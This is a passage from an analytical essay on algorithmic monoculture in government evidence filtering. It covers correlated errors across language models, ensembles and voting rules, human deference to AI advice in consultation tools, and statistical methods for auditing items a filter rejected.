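Each agency gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does. So both switch, and both end up with 7.76 instead of 7.84. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which adding a road to a network can slow everyone's journey.

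They explain the reason with a committee that has to hire two people. After hiring its first choice, it can take the runner-up from the same list or meet again to rank the remaining candidates afresh. Under their assumptions it should meet again, because a fresh ranking may correct a mistake in the old one. Having a second agency with its own staff has much the same effect as meeting again.

Their theorem rests on two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second choice. The firm that chooses second must also do better when the firm ahead of it ranks less accurately. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total.

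The theorem shows only that such an algorithm exists. In the example, sharing is better when the algorithm is right more than 96% of the time, and the loss below that point is about 1%. This is therefore a good argument against approving a shared filter merely because it beat each agency's own filter in a test, but a weak one against a filter that is far better than what agencies have now.

### Hedden and Raghavan's defence

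Manish Raghavan later co-wrote a detailed defence of monoculture with the philosopher Brian Hedden. They mostly discuss hiring, and they start with critics' most common complaint, that if every firm uses the same algorithm, an applicant it rejects is excluded everywhere.

They reply that this gets hiring wrong, because firms have a fixed number of jobs to fill. When one firm hires the top candidate, the next has to take the runner-up, even if both use the same list. With 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share a list.

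Critics might answer that a shared algorithm could shut out a whole ethnic group, because one algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than ninety algorithms are to all share that bias. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a candidate can also lose under polyculture without any algorithm ranking them last. Someone whom every firm ranks second may get no offer if each firm prefers a different person. If every available algorithm has an extreme bias against some group, monoculture is sure to shut a group out, while polyculture may not. If no algorithm has such a bias, monoculture is the safer system.

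They give similar answers when the complaint is about fairness or effects over time. A shared algorithm doesn't have to leave the same people jobless every year, since its rankings change as people gain experience. Polyculture, where firms use different algorithms, can leave the same person jobless even when the rankings change. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, so the firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms still hire A and C, and B is jobless again.

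Another objection is that a single algorithm gives everyone one target to game. Hedden and Raghavan accept that this may be true of a simple algorithm, but under polyculture an applicant can also pick one firm and game its algorithm. Averaging several algorithms into one score may discourage both tactics, because a trick that works on one of them barely moves the average.

Hedden and Raghavan take the objections about information more seriously. Many independent algorithms contain more information than one, and in a model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, firms in a polyculture come ever closer to hiring only the best candidates as the number of firms grows. Hedden and Raghavan give three replies. First, real algorithms don't err independently. Second, firms that can profit from finding overlooked candidates will look for new information, which limits the damage. They cite a result that when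 firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the total benefit falls by at most half, and usually by much less. Third, a monoculture can contain a polyculture, because its single algorithm can be an ensemble, several models whose outputs are combined.

In simulations with 1,000 candidates, the candidates' true values had a standard deviation of 1, and each firm saw those values with a random error whose standard deviation was 0.5. Ordinary monoculture did worst. Polyculture did better, and the ensemble, a monoculture that averaged all the firms' estimates, did slightly better still because every hiring decision drew on what all the firms knew.

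Perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that it explores too little. In a simple example, players take turns choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts, and each picks the machine with the better record so far. If the better machine has an unlucky start, players abandon it and never find out that it was better. One unlucky start misleads everyone if they all share a record, but if several groups keep separate records, each group would have to suffer the same bad luck. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a shared record is more likely than separate ones to leave society wrong about which machine is better.

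They think good design can help here too. Google deliberately shows some results it expects to be worse, to learn about them. A few users who ignore the recommendations can also supply enough information for the rest. In simulations of repeated hiring, polyculture beat ordinary monoculture, but an ensemble monoculture lost far less value over time than either.

### Does the defence work for evidence?

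The reply about exclusion depends on there being a fixed number of places, which is true of some filtering. If a minister's daily briefing has room for twenty items, twenty get in whichever system picks them, and a sound report that drops out makes room for another. Officials' reading time is also limited, so a filter that only ranks items will leave about the same number unread however agencies organise the filtering.

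A filter that rejects every report below a threshold doesn't accept a fixed number of reports, so when it wrongly rejects 50 out of 1,000, no others replace them. Hedden and Raghavan consider the equivalent case in hiring. They concede that applicants would then have a better chance under polyculture, but object that this implicitly assumes polyculture offers more jobs.

That objection doesn't apply to agencies reading reports. In the example of the ten agencies, each agency reads 950 reports under either arrangement, so independent filters require no extra reading. They spread the same 9,500 readings over all 1,000 reports, while the shared filter concentrates them on the same 950. This is possible because ten agencies can all read the same report, whereas ten firms can't all hire the same person. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that this difference matters, using the example of film awards.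 If every jury used the same ranking, one actor could win every award, and monoculture would exclude more people.

So limited reading time is not enough by itself to make Hedden and Raghavan's reply work. If ten agencies each read the top 100 items on one shared list, the government reads 100 items. If they divide the list, with one agency reading the first hundred, the next reading the second hundred, and so on, it reads 1,000. The reply works in this second case because a shared ranking with an agreed division of labour resembles hiring.

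The argument from competition is weaker in government. A firm makes money by finding a brilliant candidate whom everyone else overlooked, but a ministry usually gains little from finding an overlooked report. Governments sometimes create a similar incentive on purpose by keeping rival intelligence agencies. The reassuring result also depends on the freedom to look elsewhere, which ministries lose if a central office orders them all to use its filter.

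The worry about exploration applies here almost unchanged. A filter that gives a source a low rating stops passing on its reports, so officials never learn whether the source's later reports were right. To find out, a central filter would have to deliberately let through some low-scoring reports, which officials with too much to read will not welcome.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that the remaining option, an ensemble, is practical, because copying the judgment of many hiring managers would mean asking all of them about every candidate, which defeats the purpose of an algorithm. This is less of a problem for AI filters, since running ten models on a report costs little. The bigger difficulty is that Hedden and Raghavan assume independence in their simulations. Averaging ten independent estimates reduces an error of 0.5 to about 0.16, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging reduces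 it only to 0.40. Whether an ensemble can substitute for real diversity therefore depends on how alike the models are.

### Twenty-seven programs and one million tests

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. One way to make critical software safer was to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions at once and use the majority output. The safety calculations assumed that the teams would make mistakes independently of one another.

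The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in a 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million inputs. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more often than independent errors would explain, because programmers working separately had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed at once.

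The students had at least learned to program from different people. Today's language models have read much of the same text.

### How alike are different models?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often more than 350 models make the same mistakes. One of their datasets contains the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. On a harder set of questions, answered by 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

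This 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It can't be used as r in the formula for effective judges, because r depends on how often both models are wrong. For example, if two filters can only keep or reject a report and both misjudge it, they must have made the same mistake. They therefore agree 100% of the time when both err, even if their errors are independent.

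Still, buyers can use the study to judge which models are likely to share errors. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On the set of four-option questions, accuracy predicted overlap better than having the same developer did. The models date from early 2025 or before. If the pattern has continued, today's models make far fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

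A buyer also can't judge the overlap from the vendors' names. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Shared errors also distort testing. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, those less accurate than the grader usually scored too high, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. An agency that checks its filter with a second model would tend to overrate the filter for the same reason.

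The study includes a simulation that resembles the case of the ten agencies. Twenty firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If they all use one model, three-quarters of the applicants get no interview anywhere. If each firm chooses at random, only 0.3% get none. With a varied set of language models, about 20% get none. Some of those applicants were surely unsuitable, so 20% isn't an error rate. But it suggests that buying different models recovers much, though well short of all, of what a monoculture loses.

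Accuracy mattered as well as diversity. In a related simulation, in which each firm could hire one person, firms found the best applicants when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models were more alike than randomly selected ones, but also more accurate. An agency therefore shouldn't buy a bad model just because it differs from the ones other agencies use.

### Three models, one set of evidence

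Models from different companies can also make the same mistake because they were given the same text. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *CAAFC*, gave three models, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, the same web summaries and asked them to judge 500 real-world claims that people had already labelled. On 57 claims, all three models gave the same verdict, and it contradicted the label. Of the 122 claims labelled as supported, all three models called 23 (19%) false.

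Eldifrawi and colleagues dispute that the models were wrong, arguing that the labels relied on old or incomplete evidence. Three human reviewers looked at 100 such cases from several datasets and largely agreed that the newer evidence was better.

One of their own examples gives reason for doubt. The claim was that the US Surgeon General had previously said masks were not effective at preventing the public from catching the coronavirus. The web summary explained that officials had discouraged people from buying masks early in 2020 to save supplies, and later reversed the advice. All three models, each from a different company, called the claim false. But the Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, had said almost exactly that on Twitter in February 2020. The claim was about what he had said, but the summary mostly explained why the advice changed. The models probably made the same mistake because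 a single search tool selected what they all read.

The researchers then removed the disputed claims from the test, and their system's accuracy on the original evidence rose from 78% to 88%. Removing them may be fair if the labels were out of date. Doing so routinely would be dangerous, because an auditor who discards every case where all the models disagree with the answer key also discards every mistake that all the models share.

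### What counts as too much agreement?

In the earlier example, the five judges never influenced each other, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.25 because some reports were harder than others. Differences in difficulty could explain part of the overlap in any such measurement. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, asked how much of the overlap in Kim and colleagues' data they explain.

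They fitted a statistical model, of a kind exam boards use, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. They then looked for agreement beyond what this would predict. Most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and some pairs of AI models agreed slightly less than predicted.

Jo and colleagues also found the opposite problem, that models with shared weaknesses can seem to err independently. The only way to tell which questions are hard is to see which ones models get wrong. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, any question that they all got wrong simply looked hard, so their errors seemed independent. Adding other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions, revealed the OpenAI models' shared weaknesses. A monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when the only models available for comparison belong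 to it. The researchers also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any amount of agreement.

They conclude that the set of 71 models can't settle the question. The larger collection has more varied contributors, and its models do show some real monoculture, clustering by family and developer rather than by skill.

If ten filters all reject a report about an outbreak, the government misses it, whether the filters are alike or the report was hard to judge. The choice of baseline matters mainly for deciding what to do about it. If the models in one family share a blind spot, a model from another family may help. If a report is hard for every model, an eleventh model won't help, and the agency needs better information or a person who knows the province.

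The need to read correlations carefully is even clearer in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions about future events whose outcomes are now known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, though the paper gives 1.3.

The paper calls the three models a single oracle with noise, which is too strong a reading. It measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), so the same outcome enters every model's error. Suppose two forecasters guess independently of each other and of the facts, on questions where yes and no are equally common. If their guesses average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. The paper's correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't by itself mean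 that the models reason alike, though it does mean that averaging them would add little accuracy.

### What ensembles gain in practice

A few studies have tested combinations of models on the kind of work an evidence filter does. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, compared several arrangements using the same evidence on 300 claims. One small model was right on 186. When they asked it five times, with the passages in a different order each time, the majority verdict was right on 196. A majority vote of five independent judges, each with a 62% chance of being right on every claim, would have been right on at least 215.

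They also built a "tribunal", in which two models argue about a claim, a third checks their quotations without being told which side each was meant to support, and fixed rules turn the result into a verdict. It gave no verdict on almost half the claims. Using a checker from a different model family made the tribunal's verdicts neither more accurate nor more independent of the single model's, though it should have helped if families have different weaknesses. These were small open models, and leading ones might behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model from a second supplier will provide an independent check.

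The three-model fact-checker from Hobbs and Hinson's company supports the same conclusion, since it was barely more accurate than its best single model.

Sometimes models do make different mistakes, and the problem is how to use those differences. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), three language models checked scientific claims and made quite different mistakes. Qwen3 answered "not enough evidence" for a third of the claims that the evidence supported, but it labelled only 2 contradicted claims as supported, while Mistral mislabelled 57 that way. A simpler kind of program, which only judges whether one text follows from another, was right on between 153 and 190 of the claims that each language model got wrong.

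Merging the program's verdicts with Qwen3's in an ensemble corrected 11 mistakes but overrode 133 correct answers. The weaker judge was right on some items that the stronger one got wrong, but nothing in its answers showed which ones to trust. Agreement was more useful, because a verdict that Qwen3 and the program shared was right 91% of the time. So the best use of a second model may be to find the items on which two models disagree and send those to a person.

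The voting rule matters as well. Suppose three independent filters each wrongly reject 5% of sound reports and wrongly accept 10% of unreliable ones.

| Rule | Sound reports rejected | Unreliable reports accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 5% | 10% |
| Keep if any of the three keeps it | 0.01% | 27% |
| Keep if at least two keep it | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Keep only if all three keep it | 14% | 0.1% |

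Requiring agreement nearly triples the number of sound reports lost. An agency watching for outbreaks would want the second row, and one checking leaked documents might want the last. Choosing a voting rule involves the same value judgment as choosing a threshold. If the three filters are one model under three names, every row has the same figures as the first.

Models can also share errors that no voting rule can fix. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies what happens when several models learn from one dataset. It separates errors caused by chance in training from errors caused by the data. Chance errors differ from run to run, so training the model again can help. But if the data contain no examples of some rare group, every model trained on them may reject the same sound case, however many models there are.

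Suppose one report in a thousand comes from a particular mountain district. A training set of 1,000 reports has a 37% chance of containing none from that district, while a set of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance. Training five models on the same 1,000 reports leaves the chance at 37%. For the people whose reports are filtered least accurately, adding training data is likely to help more than adding models.

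Ensembles still have some value. They cost little, they even out some of the chance differences between runs, and a British tool for transport consultations already uses one. But an ensemble run by a single office is a single system, with one collection of sources, one voting rule and one set of instructions. An attack that works on one of its models may well work on the others.

### Uniform advice, and the people who take it

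A shared filter affects what agencies do next as well as what they read. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* explores this with a simulation of 100 research teams. Each team's strategy consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, and the value of one choice can depend on others. Teams can experiment with choices in their own field, copy a successful neighbour, or ask an AI tool that advises on ten of the choices. The simplest tool advises every team to copy those ten choices from whichever team is currently doing best.

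The uniform advice reliably raised the teams' final results only when the ten choices had little to do with the other ten and teams asked for it in moderation. It helped most when teams had little expertise of their own. Teams with expertise in 15 of the 20 choices made quick progress with the tool but often finished worse than they would have without it, because they had all settled early on a decent strategy and stopped looking for a better one. Where the choices were closely connected, teams wasted time on advice that didn't suit their situation. The tool reduced the variety of strategies by 25% on average.

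Copying a random team from the top tenth, instead of always copying the best one, helped only where uniform advice could already work. Advice tailored to each team's other choices helped in many more cases, but the tool in the simulation had all the relevant information about each team, which is a generous assumption.

This is a model of research with made-up problems, so its percentages don't transfer to government, but its main distinction does. Agencies lose little by sharing one good test of whether a photograph is authentic, because the answer depends little on who is asking. But whether a weak report deserves an hour of somebody's time depends on what else the agency knows and what it is responsible for.

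People might also resist a shared error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested whether the three models' mistakes had spread to the human forecasters on Metaculus, the website its questions came from. It tracked 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth, and once the analysis allowed for that, the models had no detectable influence.

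The models' biases don't seem to have been new, either. Before ChatGPT, the forecasters overestimated much the same subjects as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. The resemblance disappeared afterwards, though with only five areas this could easily be chance. The most likely explanation is that the models learned people's existing biases from their writing. If so, a shared filter would tend to confirm what officials already believe, and its errors would be harder to notice than unfamiliar errors.

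The finding that the errors hadn't spread is weak evidence of safety. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually hard to mislead. The average squared gap between their forecasts and the outcomes was about half that of the best model, so they had little reason to defer to it. They could also check it by reading the news themselves, which an official who sees only what the filter lets through can't do.

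## Why human reviewers miss the filter's mistakes, and how to find them

The usual safeguard against a filter's mistakes is human review. But reviewers who see the filter's answer before forming their own tend to accept it, and they rarely see the evidence it rejected. Even an official who distrusts the filter cannot tell that a particular report is missing.

### Deference to automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated systems and to discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. A reviewer who misses a report that the filter wrongly rejected makes an error of omission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of both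 kinds of error from work with older automated systems, in settings such as aviation.

People can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but they may need to find out that it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI model that argued for one answer. Among participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation, a model with a record of wrong advice was persuasive 21% of the time, compared with 67% for a model that had always been right. Without that feedback, the figures were 48% for the model that had been wrong and 38% for the one that had been right.

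The questions were so hard that people choosing between two answers in a trial run got only 47% right, so they had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against. But officials who read filtered evidence are usually in the same position as the group without feedback, because nobody tells them what the filter wrongly rejected.

AI advice can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, chosen because the AI model nearly always got them wrong. In one of their five experiments, people declined to answer 44% of the questions when they had no AI, and 3% when they could consult one. In another, AI advice raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100 and cut the share of correct answers from 28%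 to 10%. Paying people for right answers and fining them for wrong ones raised the share they got right with AI advice to only 17%. "We can't tell yet" is often the right answer to an early report of an outbreak, and a confident score from a filter may make officials less willing to say it.

Other experiments found much less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and cadets at the West Point military academy in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before seeing the AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, and corrected a mistake after seeing correct advice in 29. These results suggest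 that reviewers don't accept everything, but both experiments tested how people respond to advice about a case in front of them, not whether they notice that a case is missing.

Reviewers also catch some mistakes much more easily than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants caught 82% of slips such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for which figures counted. They made fewer corrections when they had to enter the right figure themselves, and a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI did better. When a filter misjudges a source's credibility, it makes the kind of mistake that is harder to catch, because there is no visible slip such as a confused digit.

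### The transport department's consultation tool

A British government department that consults the public may receive tens of thousands of written replies. Analysts draw up a list of themes, such as cost or access for disabled people, and mark which ones each reply mentions. A point that matches no theme drops out of the totals, so leaving a theme off the list has much the same effect as wrongly rejecting evidence.

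The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a tool that does both jobs, using Google's Gemini models. CAT has analysed about 200,000 replies, and the department estimates that it saves 50% to 70% of the cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation.

The evaluators tested the tool in two ways. In blind tests, people and the tool analysed the same replies independently. In live use, officials started from the tool's themes, read a random sample of replies and changed any themes they disagreed with. On some questions, researchers then checked which themes the tool had assigned to each reply and corrected the assignments they disagreed with. The evaluators compared the tool's original output with the edited version.

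| Measure | Blind tests | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the human themes that the tool found | 75% | 90% |
| Agreement on which themes each reply mentions (F1) | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Deference probably accounts for part of the gap, but we can't tell how much from these figures. The live tests mostly used different surveys, and the department had upgraded the tool before some of them. Another AI model judged which themes matched in the blind tests, whereas officials' edits determined the matches in live use. One survey, on national transport strategy, appears in both sets of theme tests. For that survey, the tool found about 75% of the themes on three questions in blind tests and 84% on 19 questions in live use, a smaller gap than the overall one. The evaluators acknowledge the risk of anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see.

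Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect more cleanly by keeping the material the same. They had five people label the themes in each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. When people worked alone, their majority verdict included 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. When other people saw GPT-4's suggestions first, the figure was 81% to 87%, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster.

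The suggestions also changed the findings. People working alone found four excerpts in which someone said they had based their decision on data, while people who saw the suggestions found 19. A health department could have drawn quite different conclusions about why residents got vaccinated. Some of the extra labels may have been right, since a suggestion can help people notice something they overlooked. The participants were also paid online workers doing a deliberately ambiguous task, and specialists might defer less to the suggestions.

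### What 125 reviewers changed

Consult is a similar tool from the Incubator for AI, a British government team that builds AI products. The team's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers the tool's use on a Department for Work and Pensions consultation about health and disability benefits. 125 people checked the themes that Consult had assigned to 87,738 replies. Two people separately checked each of the first 17,000 replies, and one person checked each of the rest. In that second phase, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of replies. The median review took 19 seconds.

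Consult's F1 score against a single reviewer was 0.816, while two reviewers compared with each other scored 0.710. The Incubator concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

However, both reviewers in the human comparison had seen Consult's output, which favours the tool. If two reviewers each change 20% of a tool's answers, with no overlap, the tool agrees with each reviewer on 80% of the answers, but the reviewers agree with each other on only 60%. These rates would be the same even if every change corrected a real mistake, meaning that the tool was wrong on 40% of the answers and each reviewer on 20%. The two scores also come from different phases, and policy experts gave feedback on the list of themes in between.

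The reviewers' work can also be read more favourably. Nineteen seconds is long enough to read a short reply, and the replies people checked in under five seconds averaged 14 words. Reviewers spent longer on long replies and changed more than a quarter of Consult's answers, so they weren't simply approving everything. They added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498. They could notice what Consult had left out because they had the whole reply in front of them. An official who sees only the reports a filter accepted has nothing similar to compare them with.

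The transport department's blind tests are better evidence that such tools can match people. On about 8,600 replies, nearly all from blind tests, agreement after allowing for chance was 0.56 between the tool and people, slightly above the 0.52 among the people, most of whom were online workers. On one question that two of the department's own researchers coded blind, the researchers agreed with each other at 0.77 and the tool agreed with human coding at 0.60, though the sample was only 50 replies. The tool's biggest lead, 0.92 against 0.75, came from a survey where researchers had edited the tool's own answers.

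So these tools seem to agree with people about as well as ordinary annotators agree with each other, and perhaps less well than trained researchers do. The scores can also change for reasons that are hard to identify. On replies submitted through a campaign website, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers in the first phase, and about 0.86 in the second. The Incubator found this encouraging but didn't explain the rise, which could be due to changes in the themes or in how people reviewed as much as to any improvement in the tool.

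### Checking only what the filter accepts

The filter from the earlier example rejects 450 of 500 unreliable items and 475 of 9,500 sound ones, and accepts the other 9,075. Of those, 9,025 are sound, so an auditor who checked only accepted items would find the filter right 99.4% of the time.

Suppose the agency replaces it with a filter that rejects 495 of the unreliable items and half of the sound ones. It accepts 4,755 items, of which 4,750 are sound, so the same check gives a score of 99.9%. The auditor would report an improvement, although the new filter discards ten times as much sound evidence.

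Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because a decision about each case determines whether anyone learns the right answer. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where courts find out whether the defendants they release reoffend, but not whether those they detain would have. Medicine has a related problem called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that a test's measured accuracy can be misleading if only some patients, not chosen at random, have the definitive examination.

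Unequal treatment can stay hidden in the same way. If a filter rejects 20% of sound reports from one region and 2% from another, the reports it accepts from both may still be equally reliable. An auditor who looked only at the accepted reports would then conclude that the filter treated the regions alike. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the general point that a measure based on accepted people can't detect disparities among those turned down.

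### When old verdicts become the answer key

A filter's mistakes can persist after an agency replaces it. The cheapest way to train or test the new filter is to use the old filter's human-reviewed verdicts, which may still contain many mistakes.

Suppose an agency chooses its next filter by how often each candidate agrees with the old filter's verdicts after human review. The old filter judged 1,000 items and got 100 wrong. Reviewers corrected 30 of these, about the rate at which Beck and colleagues' participants caught errors that required understanding the rules. The reviewed verdicts still contain 70 mistakes, so a new filter that was right about every item would score 93%. An exact copy of the old filter would disagree only with the 30 corrections and score 97%, so the agency would choose it over the perfect filter.

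Schroeder and colleagues measured this kind of inflation. Against labels from people working alone, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.47 and Meta's Llama 0.44. Against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, each model scored 0.79. The models' labels were the same in both tests, so the higher scores came entirely from differences in the human labels.

Agencies that use different filters may find mistakes by comparing their records, but if they all share one filter, there may be no independent judgments left to compare. An agency can still check for mistakes by keeping a set of items that people have judged without seeing any machine's answer, and testing every new filter on it.

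### Sampling the rejected items

To find wrong rejections, auditors need to draw a random sample of rejected items and have people judge them without knowing the filter's verdict. Reviewers who receive only rejected items will know the verdict anyway, so auditors should mix in some accepted ones. Reviewers should judge whether each item is sound, not whether the filter applied its rules correctly. If they had checked only the rules, they would have approved Facebook's removal of posts calling COVID-19 man-made, because Facebook banned that claim at the time.

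Reviewers can still use a machine's answer once they have given their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project to label text in several languages, showed people the model's labels only after they had made their own judgments. The model then helped find examples that people had overlooked.

Suppose that people judge 300 rejected items and find that the filter was right about all of them. That doesn't mean it never wrongly rejects anything. If a share p of all rejected items were sound, the chance of finding none in the sample would be

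(1 − p)³⁰⁰

At p = 1%, this is about 5%. The auditors can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below 1%. In general, if a sample of n items contains no mistakes, the upper limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A limit of 1% sounds low, but if the filter has rejected a million items, up to 10,000 of them could still be sound.

The limit is also a poor guide to how much of the important evidence the filter kept. Suppose a filter scanning for outbreaks keeps 425 of 100,000 articles, roughly the proportion in the Korean study, and all 425 matter. If 1% of the rejected articles matter too, the filter has lost 996 important articles and kept only 30% of the total. To be 95% confident that the filter had kept at least 95% of the important articles, auditors would have to check about 13,000 rejected articles and find none that mattered. At a minute each,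 that would take one person about 28 working days.

Lawyers face this problem when they use software to search for documents relevant to a court case. They use the term *elusion* for the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that a sample of 2,399 documents can estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, and describes an "odd fixation" on the number 2,399 in the profession. The margin of error is that wide only when about half the unreviewed documents are relevant. If none of the 2,399 are relevant, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.13%.

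Lawyers often stop reviewing if a sample contains no relevant documents, and otherwise continue for a while and test again. This practice is flawed because, as *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) points out, repeated testing makes it more likely that a sample will pass by chance. If 1% of the rejected items are sound, one sample of 300 has a 5% chance of containing none of them. If auditors draw ten such samples without improving the filter, the chance that at least one contains none is about 40%. They should therefore decide in advance how many samples to draw, and publish all the results.

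Random samples are best at finding common mistakes. The transport department calculated that, for 5,000 replies and 15 main themes each mentioned in at least 5% of replies, its officials should read 120 replies to be 95% confident of seeing every theme. But if only five people had raised a point, a sample of 120 would miss it 89% of the time. The tool does look for rare points separately, but if it missed one, the officials probably would too. Missing rare points may be acceptable when a department wants to know which views are widespread, but not when an agency is looking for the first report of an outbreak.

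### Sampling by language and source

A random sample of all rejected items will contain few from small groups. If 4% of rejected items are in a regional language, a sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them, too few to measure an error rate. Auditors can instead draw a separate sample from each language and type of source. In this invented example, a filter has rejected 100,000 items:

| Source | Items rejected | Items checked | Sound items found | Estimated sound items rejected |
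|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports in the main language | 95,000 | 300 | 3 | 950 |
| Reports in a regional language | 4,000 | 300 | 60 | 800 |
| Anonymous text messages | 1,000 | 300 | 30 | 100 |

The auditors found 93 sound items among the 900 they checked, or 10%. This overstates the overall rate because they checked a far larger share of the two small groups. The last column corrects for this by applying each group's rate to all its rejected items. The estimated total is 1,850 sound items, or just under 2% of all rejected items, and nearly half of them come from groups that supplied only 5% of the rejected items.

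*PinSieve* (2026) describes a live content-screening system that uses the same principle. Staff check some of the items the system passes automatically, and each checked item counts in inverse proportion to its chance of being chosen, so an item with a 1 in 100 chance counts as 100 items.

The people who check each group need to know its language and circumstances. If they misread the regional dialect in the same way as the filter, they will confirm the filter's mistakes.

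### Using a second model to direct the checks

Auditors can find mistakes faster by looking where two models disagree. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested a system in which one AI model answered questions about heart disease and another checked each claim against European medical guidelines. The answering model then rechecked 300 claims the checker had accepted, and disputed 11. A doctor judged all 11, along with 89 chosen at random from the other 289, without seeing the models' verdicts.

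The doctor found mistakes in three of the 11 disputed claims (27.3%) and two of the 89 random ones (2.2%). Because these numbers are small, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 57% for disputed claims and from 1% to 8% for the others.

But checking only disputed claims would have missed most of the mistakes. If 2.2% of the 289 undisputed claims were wrong, they contained six or seven mistakes, compared with three among the disputed claims. As the previous section explained, two models can make the same mistake, and only a random check can find those shared mistakes. Weighting the two groups by size gives an overall error rate of 3.2%.

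The doctor was looking for wrong acceptances. To find wrong rejections, an agency would run a second model on the rejected items and have people check those the second model would have kept. They would probably find many, since in the same test only 45% to 51% of the claims the checker flagged were real errors.

Running the same model several times can also help. A single run of the medical checker caught 36% to 41% of the errors that the audit later confirmed, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. A model's stated certainty may be less useful. The Department for Transport found that its model's output indicated near certainty about every theme assignment the team tested, including those that reviewers thought were wrong.

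### Ranking or excluding

An agency can have its filter rank items instead of excluding them. A busy official may still never reach the low-ranked ones, but they remain available for later searches, and each agency can decide how far down to read. A health ministry might read twice as far during an epidemic without asking anyone to change the filter.

Reviewers still have to decide when to stop reading a ranked list of documents. In legal work, according to *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023), they often set a target, such as finding 90% of the relevant documents, and stop when an estimate suggests they have reached it. That estimate may come from a model trained to recognise relevant documents. If the model misses one kind of relevant document, it will also underestimate how many of that kind remain.

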